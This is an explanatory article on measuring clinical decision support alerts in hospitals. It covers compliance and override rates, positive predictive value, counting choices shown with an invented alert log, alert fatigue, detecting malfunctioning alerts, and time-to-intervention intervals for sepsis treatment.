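# Alert compliance and time to intervention as quality measures for clinical decision support

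## Clinical alerts and the numbers used to judge them

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians warnings, risk scores or recommendations about a particular patient. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the program hospital staff use to read charts, write notes and place orders. An alert is one of these messages, shown on a clinician's screen. The clinician either follows the alert or overrides it by not doing what it recommends.

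Hospitals log how clinicians respond to alerts and use the logs to judge how well an alert works. The compliance rate, also called the acceptance rate, is a common measure of the share of alerts that clinicians follow. Another is the time to intervention, the interval from a stated starting point (often the alert) to a stated clinical action, such as the first dose of an antibiotic. Both are fairly easy to calculate, but neither measures whether the alert was right for the patient, which causes most of the problems with using them.

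### Two alerts from trigger to response

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The combination raises the risk of bleeding. When the doctor signs the order, the software checks the new drug against each drug on the patient's medication list, using a table of known interactions. It finds a match and opens a window over the order screen that shows the names of the drugs, the severity of the interaction and a recommendation, such as choosing another antibiotic. If the doctor cancels the order, the log records that the alert was followed. If the doctor keeps the order, usually after picking a reason from a short list, the log records an override. A simple rule like this triggers the alert even if the doctor has already lowered the warfarin dose and scheduled a blood test.

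Sepsis is a syndrome in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment does more good than late treatment. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine learning sepsis alert, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), at a 285-bed hospital in the northeastern United States. TREWS was trained on five years of records from three hospitals and uses a patient's history and current measurements to calculate a risk score in real time. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made the alert wait for a sign of organ dysfunction, so that a doctor would have something to check at the bedside. When the alert fires, the doctor opens a page that lists the measurements behind the score, with the most important starred. The doctor then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until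 more information comes in, and can order treatment from the same page.

Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts but confirmed sepsis in only 38% of those they evaluated, or about a third of all alerts.

The drug alert above is interruptive. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, define interruptive alerts as pop-ups that require the user to act or acknowledge. A passive alert appears in a banner, a list or a coloured flag and doesn't stop the user's work. The choice of display alone can change the numbers used to judge an alert. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a randomized trial published in January 2025, compared pop-up and passive versions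 of an alert based on one risk model. Clinicians decided to screen patients for suicide risk far more often when they got the pop-up. They documented an assessment in 22% of those encounters, compared with 8% in the same clinics between August 2021 and February 2022, before the trial. Both arms used the same kind of risk prediction, so a hospital can learn about the effect of the display from the difference between the arms, but very little about the quality of the advice.

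### Relevant or not, followed or overridden

An alert is relevant when its recommendation was right for that patient at that time. Relevance and response together give four cases.

| | Clinician follows the alert | Clinician overrides the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert is relevant** | Correct response | Missed alert, unless the clinician had a sound reason |
| **Alert is not relevant** | Mistaken compliance | Justified override |

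The "unless" in the top right cell covers many situations, such as a patient refusing the recommended drug or a clinician wanting one more piece of information first. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, published in July 2025, covers an alert about blood pressure treatment in chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 742 of its 1,243 firings. The reason they picked most often (283 times) was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, and another 188 times they said they would review the chart. A doctor who rechecks a reading before changing a drug may well be practising good medicine, but the response still appears in the log as an override. Finding out which overrides were justified requires reviewing individual cases, and McCoy and colleagues published a framework for doing this in 2012.

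How many overrides a hospital should expect depends on the alert's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its firings that are true positives. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. An alert fires for 80% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and does not fire for 90% of the others (its specificity). That makes 40 alerts for patients who have sepsis and 95 for patients who do not:

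PPV = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

If every patient with sepsis still needs the treatment that the alert recommends, clinicians who never make a mistake would follow 40 of these alerts and override 95, for a compliance rate of 30%. Clinicians who followed every alert would have a compliance rate of 100%, but they would treat 95 people for a condition they do not have. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same alert would fire for 8 of them and for 99 patients without sepsis. The PPV would drop to about 7%, and so would the compliance rate of the faultless clinicians, though neither they nor the software had changed.

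The PPV of real alerts can be near the bottom of this range. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that a 2021 independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product from a record-system company, found a PPV of 12% and a sensitivity of 33%. At that PPV, about seven in eight alerts are for patients without sepsis, so a doctor who overrides seven in eight may be correct in every override.

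PPV based on diagnoses also tends to overstate an alert's relevance. A patient with sepsis may already be receiving treatment and not need the alert. Clinicians at the TREWS hospital complained that the rule-based pop-up used before TREWS kept firing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One physician told Henry and colleagues that the pop-up prompted for another lactate test every time someone opened the chart.

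### What kind of measure this is

Health care researchers usually sort quality measures by a scheme that the physician Avedis Donabedian set out in 1966. Structure measures describe what a hospital has, such as a record system that checks for drug interactions. Process measures describe what its staff do. Outcome measures describe what happens to patients, such as whether they bleed, lose organ function or die. The compliance rate and the time to intervention are both process measures.

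*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports process and outcome measures for a sepsis alert at two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert comes from a machine-learning model called COMPOSER and goes to nurses, who can answer, among other things, that they will notify the doctor immediately, that treatment is already in progress, or that they suspect no infection. The process measure was compliance with the sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments with time limits. In the five months to April 2023, 53.4% of septic patients received care that met the bundle, while the researchers' statistical model had predicted 48.4% without the alert. The outcome measure was death in hospital, which occurred in 9.5% of septic patients, against a predicted 11.4%. The study was a before-and-after comparison without randomization,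 and Boussina and colleagues say that it cannot settle cause and effect. Bundle compliance also differs from alert compliance, since a patient can receive the whole bundle without any alert having fired.

Improving a process does not always improve outcomes. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled the eight controlled studies they found, which included 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed (odds ratio 2.08, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27) but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (0.86; 0.56 to 1.34). The second interval is wide enough that a real benefit or some harm remains possible.

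Of the 13 randomized trials in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), eight found better prescribing, but ten did not report patient outcomes. Part of the reason is practical. *On the alert* (2013), a report on a European workshop about prescribing alerts, noted that mortality is easy to measure but depends on several things besides the quality of prescribing. Process measures change sooner and are more directly tied to the alert, so they end up serving as proxies for patient benefit.

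A measure is valid to the degree that it reflects what it is said to measure. A hospital's compliance rate is a valid measure of good care to the extent that care is better where the rate is higher. The arithmetic above gives one reason to doubt that the rate is valid. Another is that a low rate can have several explanations. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model's failings. Even the PPV can have this problem. The 38% for TREWS comes from the judgments of the clinicians who received the alerts, so a true case of sepsis that a doctor wrongly dismissed would count against the software.

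A reliable measure gives about the same result when someone repeats it on the same care. For example, two experts who review the same override should reach the same verdict. Small numbers also make a score unreliable. COMPOSER produced 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, or about eight per nurse over the five months. Nurses said they would notify the doctor in roughly 55% of cases. Even if every nurse had exactly that tendency, with eight alerts each, their individual rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so a ranking of the nurses would mostly reflect luck.

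### Who uses the numbers

The people who maintain the software use these numbers to tune it. A very high override rate can be the first sign that an alert is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) includes an alert that asked doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, and that fired if they entered the process before the pharmacists had finished their part. The alert needed a design change, and more diligence from doctors would not have helped.

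People differ on what counts as a good result for an alert. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston between September 2023 and March 2024. The one information systems employee first checked whether an alert fired as intended, then how people used it, and considered 20% acceptance a really good result. The clinicians talked about whether an alert was accurate and told them anything new, and they rarely found that sepsis alerts met either standard. The study covered one hospital, and most of the people the researchers emailed never replied, so the 20% is best read as one experienced person's rule of thumb.

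The same log can be used to judge clinicians, because it shows who responded to each alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) cautions managers that an override does not necessarily mean fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. A duplicate message or a known exception can also lead to an override. Several clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed in 2018 and 2019 worried that regulators might use such systems to standardize care even where the clinician disagrees, and that patients would be overtreated as a result. Such pressure could also increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against one's own evidence.

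A hospital choosing a product wants proof that it works, and figures on use are often the first available. Henry and colleagues wrote in 2022 that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, which makes the 89% for TREWS look very strong. (Their paper lists the company Bayesian Health among its authors' affiliations.) A high response rate is decent evidence that clinicians will use the product, but a buyer would need outcome data to know whether patients do better.

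### What researchers count, and alert fatigue

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to 2024, found 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at health care providers, and listed the measures reported in each. Twelve covered the number of alerts, ten covered override rate, ten covered acceptance rate, and seven covered positive predictive value (PPV). Only three covered the appropriateness of overrides, and two covered alert response time.

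If anything, these counts overstate how often reviews reported each measure, because Ray and colleagues credited a review with a measure even when it appeared only once, or when the reviewers had planned to collect it and found no data. They did not record which types of CDS each review covered, so response time may be more common in work on sepsis than their total suggests. Still, these limitations are unlikely to account for the gap between ten and three. Reviewers have mostly counted how often clinicians override alerts and have seldom reported whether the clinicians were right.

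Ray and colleagues originally set out to find how researchers measure alert fatigue, a state in which too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, lead clinicians to ignore or override alerts whether or not they matter. Only one of the 22 reviews, by Kane-Gill and colleagues in 2017, had a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy.

A high override rate is not an adequate definition of alert fatigue either. Ray and colleagues point to a 2014 study of medication alerts in which override rates varied considerably by type of alert. Drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Clinicians who dismiss every alert because they are tired should override all types at similar rates. The pattern fits better with doctors underestimating drug-interaction alerts, perhaps because of how the alerts were designed.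 A hospital that assumes fatigue might cut back these alerts and lose some that patients needed, when a clearer display of severity would have helped more.

Ray and colleagues base their own definition of alert fatigue on the appropriate response rate, the share of alerts that clinicians rightly followed or rightly overrode. Alert fatigue would be a statistically significant and sustained fall in that rate from an established baseline, after adjustment for other influences on how clinicians respond. The fall has to last because a busy season can lower the rate temporarily, and because alerts presumably take time to wear people down. They call the idea hypothetical and say it still needs empirical testing.

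This definition would improve on the override rate, since clinicians who reject bad alerts would no longer be counted as fatigued. But if staff have ignored an alert since its first day, their response rate cannot fall, so they would not be counted as fatigued either. That may be correct. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) quotes a hospital doctor who said that the alerts there were so ineffective that nobody relied on them, and so they caused no fatigue. Whether or not the staff are fatigued, the alerts do not protect patients on such a ward. The definition also takes a lot of work to apply, because someone has to decide what the right response would have been for a large enough sample of alerts over many months.

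## How a compliance rate is computed from alert logs

A compliance rate is the number of alerts followed divided by the number of alerts counted. An analyst computes it from the alert log, which records the time, patient, user, alert name and button clicked for each event. The analyst first has to decide which events to count, which events are repeats of the same alert, and what counts as following an alert. Different choices can give very different rates for the same behaviour.

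### Which alerts go into the denominator

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* counted 51.1 million alert events in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals between January and June 2023. Of these, 92.7% were passive or never appeared on a screen, and the other 3.7 million were pop-ups. The study calculated an override rate only for the pop-ups, dividing the number of events that users did not accept or acknowledge by the number of alerts presented to users. If the analysts had instead calculated a compliance rate by dividing the number of pop-ups that users followed by all 51.1 million events, it could not have exceeded 7.3%.

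A passive alert requires no response, so compliance with it is hard to score. A doctor who doesn't respond may have missed the alert, read it and disagreed, or read it and ordered the treatment from another screen. An analyst can leave passive alerts out, count each non-response as an override, or check whether the recommended order was placed within a set period. The last option comes closest to measuring what happened to the patient, but it also counts orders that the doctor would have written anyway as compliance.

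Whether silence counts as an override matters when comparing hospitals, because they use passive alerts to different degrees. In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) report on two American health systems that use the same vendor's software. Between January 2019 and June 2022, pop-ups made up 73.7% of displayed alerts at Mass General Brigham and 41.5% at Vanderbilt. Counting silence as an override would make Vanderbilt's clinicians look less compliant even if they behaved the same way as those at Mass General Brigham.

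Some hospitals have a person filter the alerts. In *Impact of pharmacist-evaluated clinical decision support system alerts* (2024), a pharmacist checked alerts about stomach-acid drugs and messaged the doctor only when something needed to change. The acceptance rate was the number of accepted messages divided by the number sent, and partial compliance counted as acceptance. The study put alerts whose trigger conditions had lapsed in a separate category. Because the denominator includes only alerts that a pharmacist considered worth acting on, the rate is weak evidence of how doctors would respond to unfiltered alerts.

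### How repeats are merged

One decision can set off the same alert several times. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers, such as ibuprofen. These alerts can fire when the doctor enters the order and again when the doctor signs it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. To prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin there, a doctor had to combine tablets of different strengths, and each combination could trigger several duplicate-drug alerts.

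Counting repeated alerts separately usually lowers the compliance rate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between January 2010 and June 2013. A repeat was the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. For the median clinician, repeats made up 26% of care reminders and 32% of drug alerts. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode 87.9% of the repeated reminders and 99.9% of the repeated drug alerts, so counting these repeats separately mostly adds overrides.

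Merging alerts also has drawbacks. Five pop-ups about one prescription interrupt the doctor five times, but a merged count includes only one. A repeat eleven months later may also concern a new decision. For an alert that recommends naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose, *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, published in December 2025, plans to report both the share of alerts that led to an accepted order and the share of patients with at least one accepted order. Readers need both figures because the second tends to rise with the number of alerts per patient, since a single acceptance is enough.

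### What counts as following an alert

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood pressure alert that was a hard stop, so doctors could not close it without responding. Clicking "accept" moved the suggested orders into a cart, where the doctor could sign them, set them aside or cancel them. During the trial in 2021 and 2022, doctors moved the suggested blood test into the cart at 28.2% of firings but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of firings produced a signed blood test order from inside the alert.

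The alert may have had a larger effect than the 9% suggests. Doctors who received it in 2021–22 signed orders in line with its recommendations, through the alert or otherwise, in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors randomly assigned to usual care. This difference of about 15 percentage points is the best evidence of the alert's effect, and an analyst could not have computed it from clicks.

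The compliance rate also depends on how the analyst counts deferrals. In the same trial, doctors overrode 59.6% of the firings in 2021–22 and answered another 14.6% with "remind me next visit". The compliance rate is 40% if every firing without an override counts as followed, 26% if deferrals count as overrides, and 30% if deferrals are removed from the denominator. The compliance and override rates add up to 100% only when the analyst classifies every counted firing as either followed or overridden.

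Click logs can also understate or overstate compliance. Some doctors in the blood pressure trial overrode the alert and typed "done" or "already discussed" as the reason. A clinician told Khan and Schnipper about another alert, which asks whether something is a problem. The doctor answers yes and signs, but must then return to the earlier screen to fix it. If the doctor never returns, the log will still show a satisfactory response. In four cases in the blood pressure trial, a patient pointed out a drug that the doctor had apparently ordered by mistake, but the log showed only a signed order.

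Massmann and colleagues measured acceptance by what the clinician ordered, not by what the clinician clicked. They counted an alert as accepted if the clinician changed the dose, chose an unaffected drug of the same class, ordered another kind of painkiller or removed the drug. Clinicians accepted 62.6% of 2,361 alerts between May 2020 and December 2024. This method can overstate acceptance. When the prescription came from an order set, a ready-made bundle of orders for one situation, 43% of the responses in those years were orders for another kind of painkiller, such as an opioid. Massmann and colleagues think the patient would probably have received the opioid anyway, as part of the bundle.

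An order that a doctor cancels after an alert and then re-enters is hard to classify as compliance or an override, because the alert log shows a cancellation but the patient still gets the drug. Park and colleagues found such orders in an emergency department in Seoul. If the doctor soon re-enters the same drug at the same dose, it makes sense to count an override, because the alert did not change the treatment. The doctor may well have checked with a pharmacist in the interval, but the order would still be an override, though a justified one.

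### One log, three rates

The following invented log contains ten alerts from one clinic. The banners at the bottom are passive, and each has a button for ordering the test.

| No. | Patient | Alert | Immediate response | By the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Drug interaction, pop-up at order entry | Kept the order | No change |
| 2 | A | Same interaction, pop-up at signing | Kept the order | No change |
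| 3 | A | Same interaction, pop-up at renewal | Kept the order | No change |
| 4 | B | Drug allergy, pop-up | Cancelled the order | Re-entered it 20 minutes later |
| 5 | C | Dose too high, pop-up | Kept the order | Lowered the dose an hour later |
| 6 | D | Blood test due, pop-up | Clicked "accept" | Never signed the order |
| 7 | E | Vaccine due, pop-up | Clicked "accept" | Signed the order |
| 8 | F | Blood pressure drug, pop-up | Clicked "remind me next visit" | No change |
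| 9 | G | Kidney test due, banner | None | Ordered the test from the usual screen |
| 10 | H | Kidney test due, banner | None | Ordered the test from the usual screen |

An analyst who relies on clicks would count the eight pop-ups and treat any cancelled order or click on "accept" as compliance. An analyst who wants to know how often the alert itself works as intended would count all ten displays, and treat only a change that the clinician made inside the alert and that lasted until the next day as compliance. An analyst who relies on final orders would merge the repeats for patient A, exclude the deferral, and record compliance for every patient whose orders matched the recommendation a day later.

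| Definition | Alerts counted | Followed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on pop-ups | 8 | 3 (nos. 4, 6, 7) | 38% |
| Lasting change made inside the alert | 10 | 1 (no. 7) | 10% |
| Final orders, repeats merged | 7 | 4 (nos. 5, 7, 9, 10) | 57% |

All of these definitions are defensible. The click count needs only the alert log. Counting lasting changes helps show whether the alert works as a shortcut for ordering. Final orders are closest to the care patients received, though the doctors of patients G and H may never have noticed the banner. Only the vaccine for patient E counts as compliance under every definition.

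Small changes to the counting rules also affect the result a lot. Merging patient A's three pop-ups raises the click rate from 38% to 50%, while counting patient B's cancelled order as an override lowers it from 38% to 25%. A clinic that changed either rule between two reports could appear to improve or worsen even if its staff did nothing differently.

### Published rates by alert type

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts, with data from 2000 to 2017. The table below lists their ranges beside figures from the studies already described. Where a study reported acceptance, the table counts the remaining alerts as overrides.

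| Alert type | Share overridden | Data from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 2000–2017 | Poly and colleagues |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 2000–2017 | Poly and colleagues |
| Dose | 82–97% | 2000–2017 | Poly and colleagues |
| Dose or drug choice in kidney disease | 74–97% | 2000–2017 | Poly and colleagues |
| Duplicate drug | 95% | 2015–2017 | Alsaidan and colleagues |
| Drug interaction and allergy, primary care | Over 99% | 2010–2013 | Ancker and colleagues |
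| Care reminders, same clinicians | 81% (median clinician) | 2010–2013 | Ancker and colleagues |
| Blood pressure treatment in kidney disease | 60%, plus 15% deferred | 2021–2022 | *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* |
| Eight frequently overridden hospital pop-ups | 86–99% | 2023 | *A Systematic Approach* |
| Painkillers and genes | 37% | 2020–2024 | Massmann and colleagues |

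Override rates have not obviously fallen over time. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a 2018 review, cites a study of two academic medical centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In January 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* still cited override rates above 90% for medication alerts.

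*The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, a Saudi study published in 2023, reports that physicians accepted an unusually high 71% to 78% of medication alerts, depending on the setting. By contrast, Alsaidan and colleagues found that doctors in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of alerts between 2015 and 2017. Duplicate-drug alerts made up four fifths of the Riyadh total, but they don't explain the gap, because the override rate without them would have been 97%. Stricter thresholds for firing alerts in the 2023 study, or a different rule for what the log records as acceptance, seem likelier explanations, but a reader can't tell which is right from the percentages alone.

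Comparisons between medication alerts and care reminders are the least reliable. Between 2010 and 2013, the New York clinicians accepted a median of 19.4% of reminders and under 1% of drug alerts. The same people used the same record system for both, so a difference in diligence is unlikely to explain the gap.

Following a drug alert usually means undoing a decision, because the alert appears after the doctor has settled on a prescription. The reminders mostly appeared when the clinician opened the chart, and suggested adding a test or a vaccine. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or merely opened the suggested order set, which is much easier than giving up a prescription. Reminders can also wait, whereas a prescription in progress needs a decision now. A doctor who opens a chart for chest pain may dismiss a cholesterol reminder and order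 the test at the next visit. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one doctor described dismissing an alert of this kind because it did not fit the reason for opening the chart.

A drug alert with an acceptance rate below 1% can get much worse without any visible change in the rate, because the rate has almost no room to fall. Small differences between such low rates also look large when expressed as ratios. In New York, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts in 2010–13, but the rates were 0.9% and 0.2%. A hospital is better off comparing each alert with its own past, or with an alert that prompts the same kind of action at the same moment.

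### Poor alerts or poor responses

A high override rate may mean that the alerts are poor, that clinicians are responding poorly to good alerts, or that the software is broken. Each of these problems can produce the same rate, but other evidence can help to tell them apart.

If the alerts are to blame, reviewers who examine individual cases should find that most overrides were justified. Two pharmacists in Riyadh judged 244 of 307 overrides from 2015–17 (79.5%) to be justified. However, they reviewed similar numbers of most alert types, so their sample does not reflect the mix that doctors saw. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, published in March 2025, also suggests that the alerts are at fault, because its reviewers rated most alerts as correct in content but many as irrelevant to the particular patient.

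The Riyadh figures also show why the override rate is a bad guide to where patients are at risk. In 2015–17, doctors overrode 97.8% of dose-range alerts, and the pharmacists judged 89% of the overrides they reviewed to be justified. Doctors overrode 49.3% of the alerts that the study calls "new drug allergy", but the pharmacists judged only 43% of the reviewed overrides to be justified. The percentages judged justified are rough because they rest on 36 or 37 cases per alert type. Even so, a manager who reviewed alert types in order of override rate, starting with the highest, would have reached the riskier alert last or nearly last.

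Prior treatment has a large effect on how clinicians respond to alerts. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians accepted 96.1% of the painkiller alerts studied by Massmann and colleagues when the patient had no earlier prescription for such a drug, but 25.1% when the last one was less than 409 days old. The researchers chose the cut-off from the same data, so it probably exaggerates the contrast a little. An override for a patient who already tolerates the drug may point to a poor alert, but it could also be a poor response. The genetic variant lets the drug build up in the blood, and these painkillers do most harm when taken for a long time at high doses, so a patient who has taken one for a year without trouble may still be at risk.

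Differences between clinicians are better evidence that responses matter. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, published in 2020, covers 102,887 alerts in an academic emergency department. Residents overrode 64% and faculty 56%, and the gap remained after adjustment for the patient's severity and other factors. This is some evidence against the idea that overrides mainly reflect expertise, since the most senior doctors overrode least, but it doesn't show that the residents were wrong. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners accepted more drug alerts partly because they have less training in pharmacology. If so, they may also have accepted more alerts that they should have overridden.

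In the New York data from 2010–13, clinicians were also 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. The reminders themselves may have overloaded clinicians, or visits with many reminders may have involved complicated patients, for whom a standard recommendation fits less often.

### Habitual override

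The calculation assumes that the clinician read the alert. Baysari and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, argue that clinicians who get too many alerts often don't read them. With enough repetition, the alert window becomes a cue, and clinicians dismiss it with little conscious intention. An analyst can then infer from the click that an alert appeared, but almost nothing about what the clinician thought of it.

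The reasons recorded in Riyadh fit this account. In 2015–17, 37.7% of overrides were logged under the menu entry for no reason selected, and another 43.3% under "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override took place. Doctors typed their own entry in 13,461 cases, and 68% of these entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". This is strong evidence that the doctors didn't want to explain themselves, but weaker evidence that they hadn't read the alerts, because someone can read a warning carefully, reject it, and still resent having to type a reason.

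Ancker and colleagues tested a related idea, that clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. They followed six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each during 2010–13. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This counts against the idea that clinicians gradually tire of each new alert. But six reminders are few, and a general habit of dismissing alerts could produce the same result. Clinicians with that habit would dismiss a new reminder from its first day, so acceptance would not fall over time.

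Doctors override nearly all repeated drug alerts, but this is equally ambiguous. They may be acting from habit, or they may have considered the first alert and seen no reason to change their decision. Timing data might distinguish the two, since a doctor who closes an alert within half a second has hardly read it.

When most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who habitually dismisses them all unread will usually be right, and a reviewer who checks only the outcome will call those overrides justified. The harm comes when the doctor dismisses a relevant alert the same way. This is a reason to assess separately whether doctors read alerts and whether they respond correctly, and neither can be determined from a logged click.

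### Finding broken alerts

Override data are most useful for finding faults in the software. An unusual pattern of overrides is enough reason to inspect the alert's rule, and the analyst doesn't need to know whether any particular clinician was right.

Rubins and colleagues describe an alert that warned anaesthetists when a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. One user overrode it, commenting that the patient had already received one. The team checked the chart and found two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker that was missing from the software's list. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. Before that, counting overrides would have made it look as if anaesthetists were ignoring a safety warning.

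Another of their cases, also from 2019–22, was an alert about a dangerous interaction between anaesthesia and certain antidepressants. Someone who wanted an easier way to take a screenshot had loosened the rule to fire for every adult, and that version went live by accident. It appeared in 2,042 patient encounters within four hours. Users complained within minutes through a feedback link in the alert, and the team repaired it the same day. The repaired alert appears in about 1.5 encounters a day.

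Hospitals can also screen the rates for problems. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023, so a panel of experts could review the worst ones in a single session. The analysts also plotted the counts over time to find sudden changes. The count for one alert, about patients whose isolation precautions did not match their infection, rose sharply in April 2023. The technical team found no error in the alert's logic, but interviews with staff showed that the rise reflected a real problem. The hospital had just ended universal masking, many of the nurses were new, and they considered the task to be outside their job.

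A network-wide compliance rate can hide a fault at one site. Rubins and colleagues mention an alert that prompted doctors to restore a patient's "primary team", which made sense in most of the network. A small community hospital did not assign patients to teams, so the alert fired for every patient there. If a user had not complained, the overrides at that hospital would have gone unnoticed in the network's average.

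The team that Khan and Schnipper interviewed in 2023–24 reviewed alerts each month if clinicians accepted about 1% or fewer. An alert that fires correctly for one patient in ten and malfunctions for the rest would exceed that threshold and escape review. Reviews seldom led to removal. The hospital retired zero to two alerts a month, out of thousands, partly because the committees that had requested an alert were reluctant to give it up.

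Free-text override comments can reveal problems that compliance rates miss. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) classified by hand every rule in their database that had at least ten override comments. According to *identifying broken clinical decision support alerts using natural language processing*, a summary by the software company Extract Systems, 62 of the 120 rules in the 2018 study were broken and another 13 could be improved. Together these made up about 26% of all active rules in the system. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because they did not examine rules with fewer than ten comments.

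The researchers then tried to rank the rules automatically so that broken ones came first. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the comments, and 17 of its 20 highest-ranked rules in the 2018 study were broken. Searching the comments for a list of words that express irritation worked nearly as well and took less effort. Ranking rules by their number of comments, which ignores the wording, did worse than a random order, according to Extract Systems. That result makes sense if clinicians often use the comment box to record ordinary clinical facts, as Rubins and colleagues say they do.

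Before this work, hospitals found such faults through comments mostly by luck. Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports that of 68 malfunctions the same group had collected earlier, users reported most through the help desk and similar channels. Only five were found because a student happened to be reading override reasons.

Override data don't show when an alert fails to fire. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that these failures are particularly hard to detect. An upgrade or a changed drug code can stop an alert from firing, and an alert that never appears produces no overrides or angry comments. If it stops firing for half the patients who need it, the compliance rate for the other half may not change. To catch this, a hospital has to monitor how often each alert fires,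 which is why the teams described by Rubins and colleagues also run automatic checks for unusual firing rates.

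## How time to intervention is measured

A doctor who follows a sepsis alert after ten minutes and one who follows it after five hours contribute equally to a compliance rate. Time to intervention captures the difference in how long their patients waited for treatment. It is hard to choose when to start counting (time zero), which clinical action should end the count, and how to handle patients for whom either event never occurs.

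### The intervals in use

Take an invented patient with pneumonia and sepsis.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Patient arrives at the emergency department |
| 10:10 | Nurse measures a temperature of 38.8°C, a pulse of 115 and a systolic blood pressure of 86 |
| 11:05 | Doctor writes "suspected pneumonia" in the notes |
| 11:15 | Laboratory reports a high lactate, and the sepsis alert fires |
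| 11:20 | Doctor opens the alert |
| 11:25 | Doctor confirms sepsis in the alert |
| 11:30 | Doctor orders an antibiotic |
| 12:10 | Nurse gives the first dose |

Here, the time from the alert to its opening is 5 minutes, to a recorded evaluation 10 minutes, to an order 15 minutes, and to treatment 55 minutes. The time from arrival to treatment is 130 minutes.

The time from alert to opening matters mainly for passive alerts, since a pop-up opens automatically. It measures how soon the message reached someone, but not whether that person acted on it. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) tracked 616 passive alerts that primary care physicians had opened. The physicians went straight on to the patient's record after opening 33.8% of them. The share was higher for alerts that recommended a drug (54.8%) than for those that only gave information (28.1%), many of which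 may have needed no action.

The time from alert to recorded evaluation can be measured only where the software prompts doctors to record an evaluation, as TREWS does. Doctors can record one before examining the patient or long after starting treatment.

The interval from alert to order is easy to compute because the record system records the time of every order. But patients benefit from the dose, which in the example came 40 minutes after the order. An interval that ends at the order misses any later delay in the pharmacy or at the bedside. In *Defining the impact of delayed antibiotic administration*, Arnold and Hollenberg (2012) used the time of the order as the time of delivery for patients at a 300-bed community hospital.

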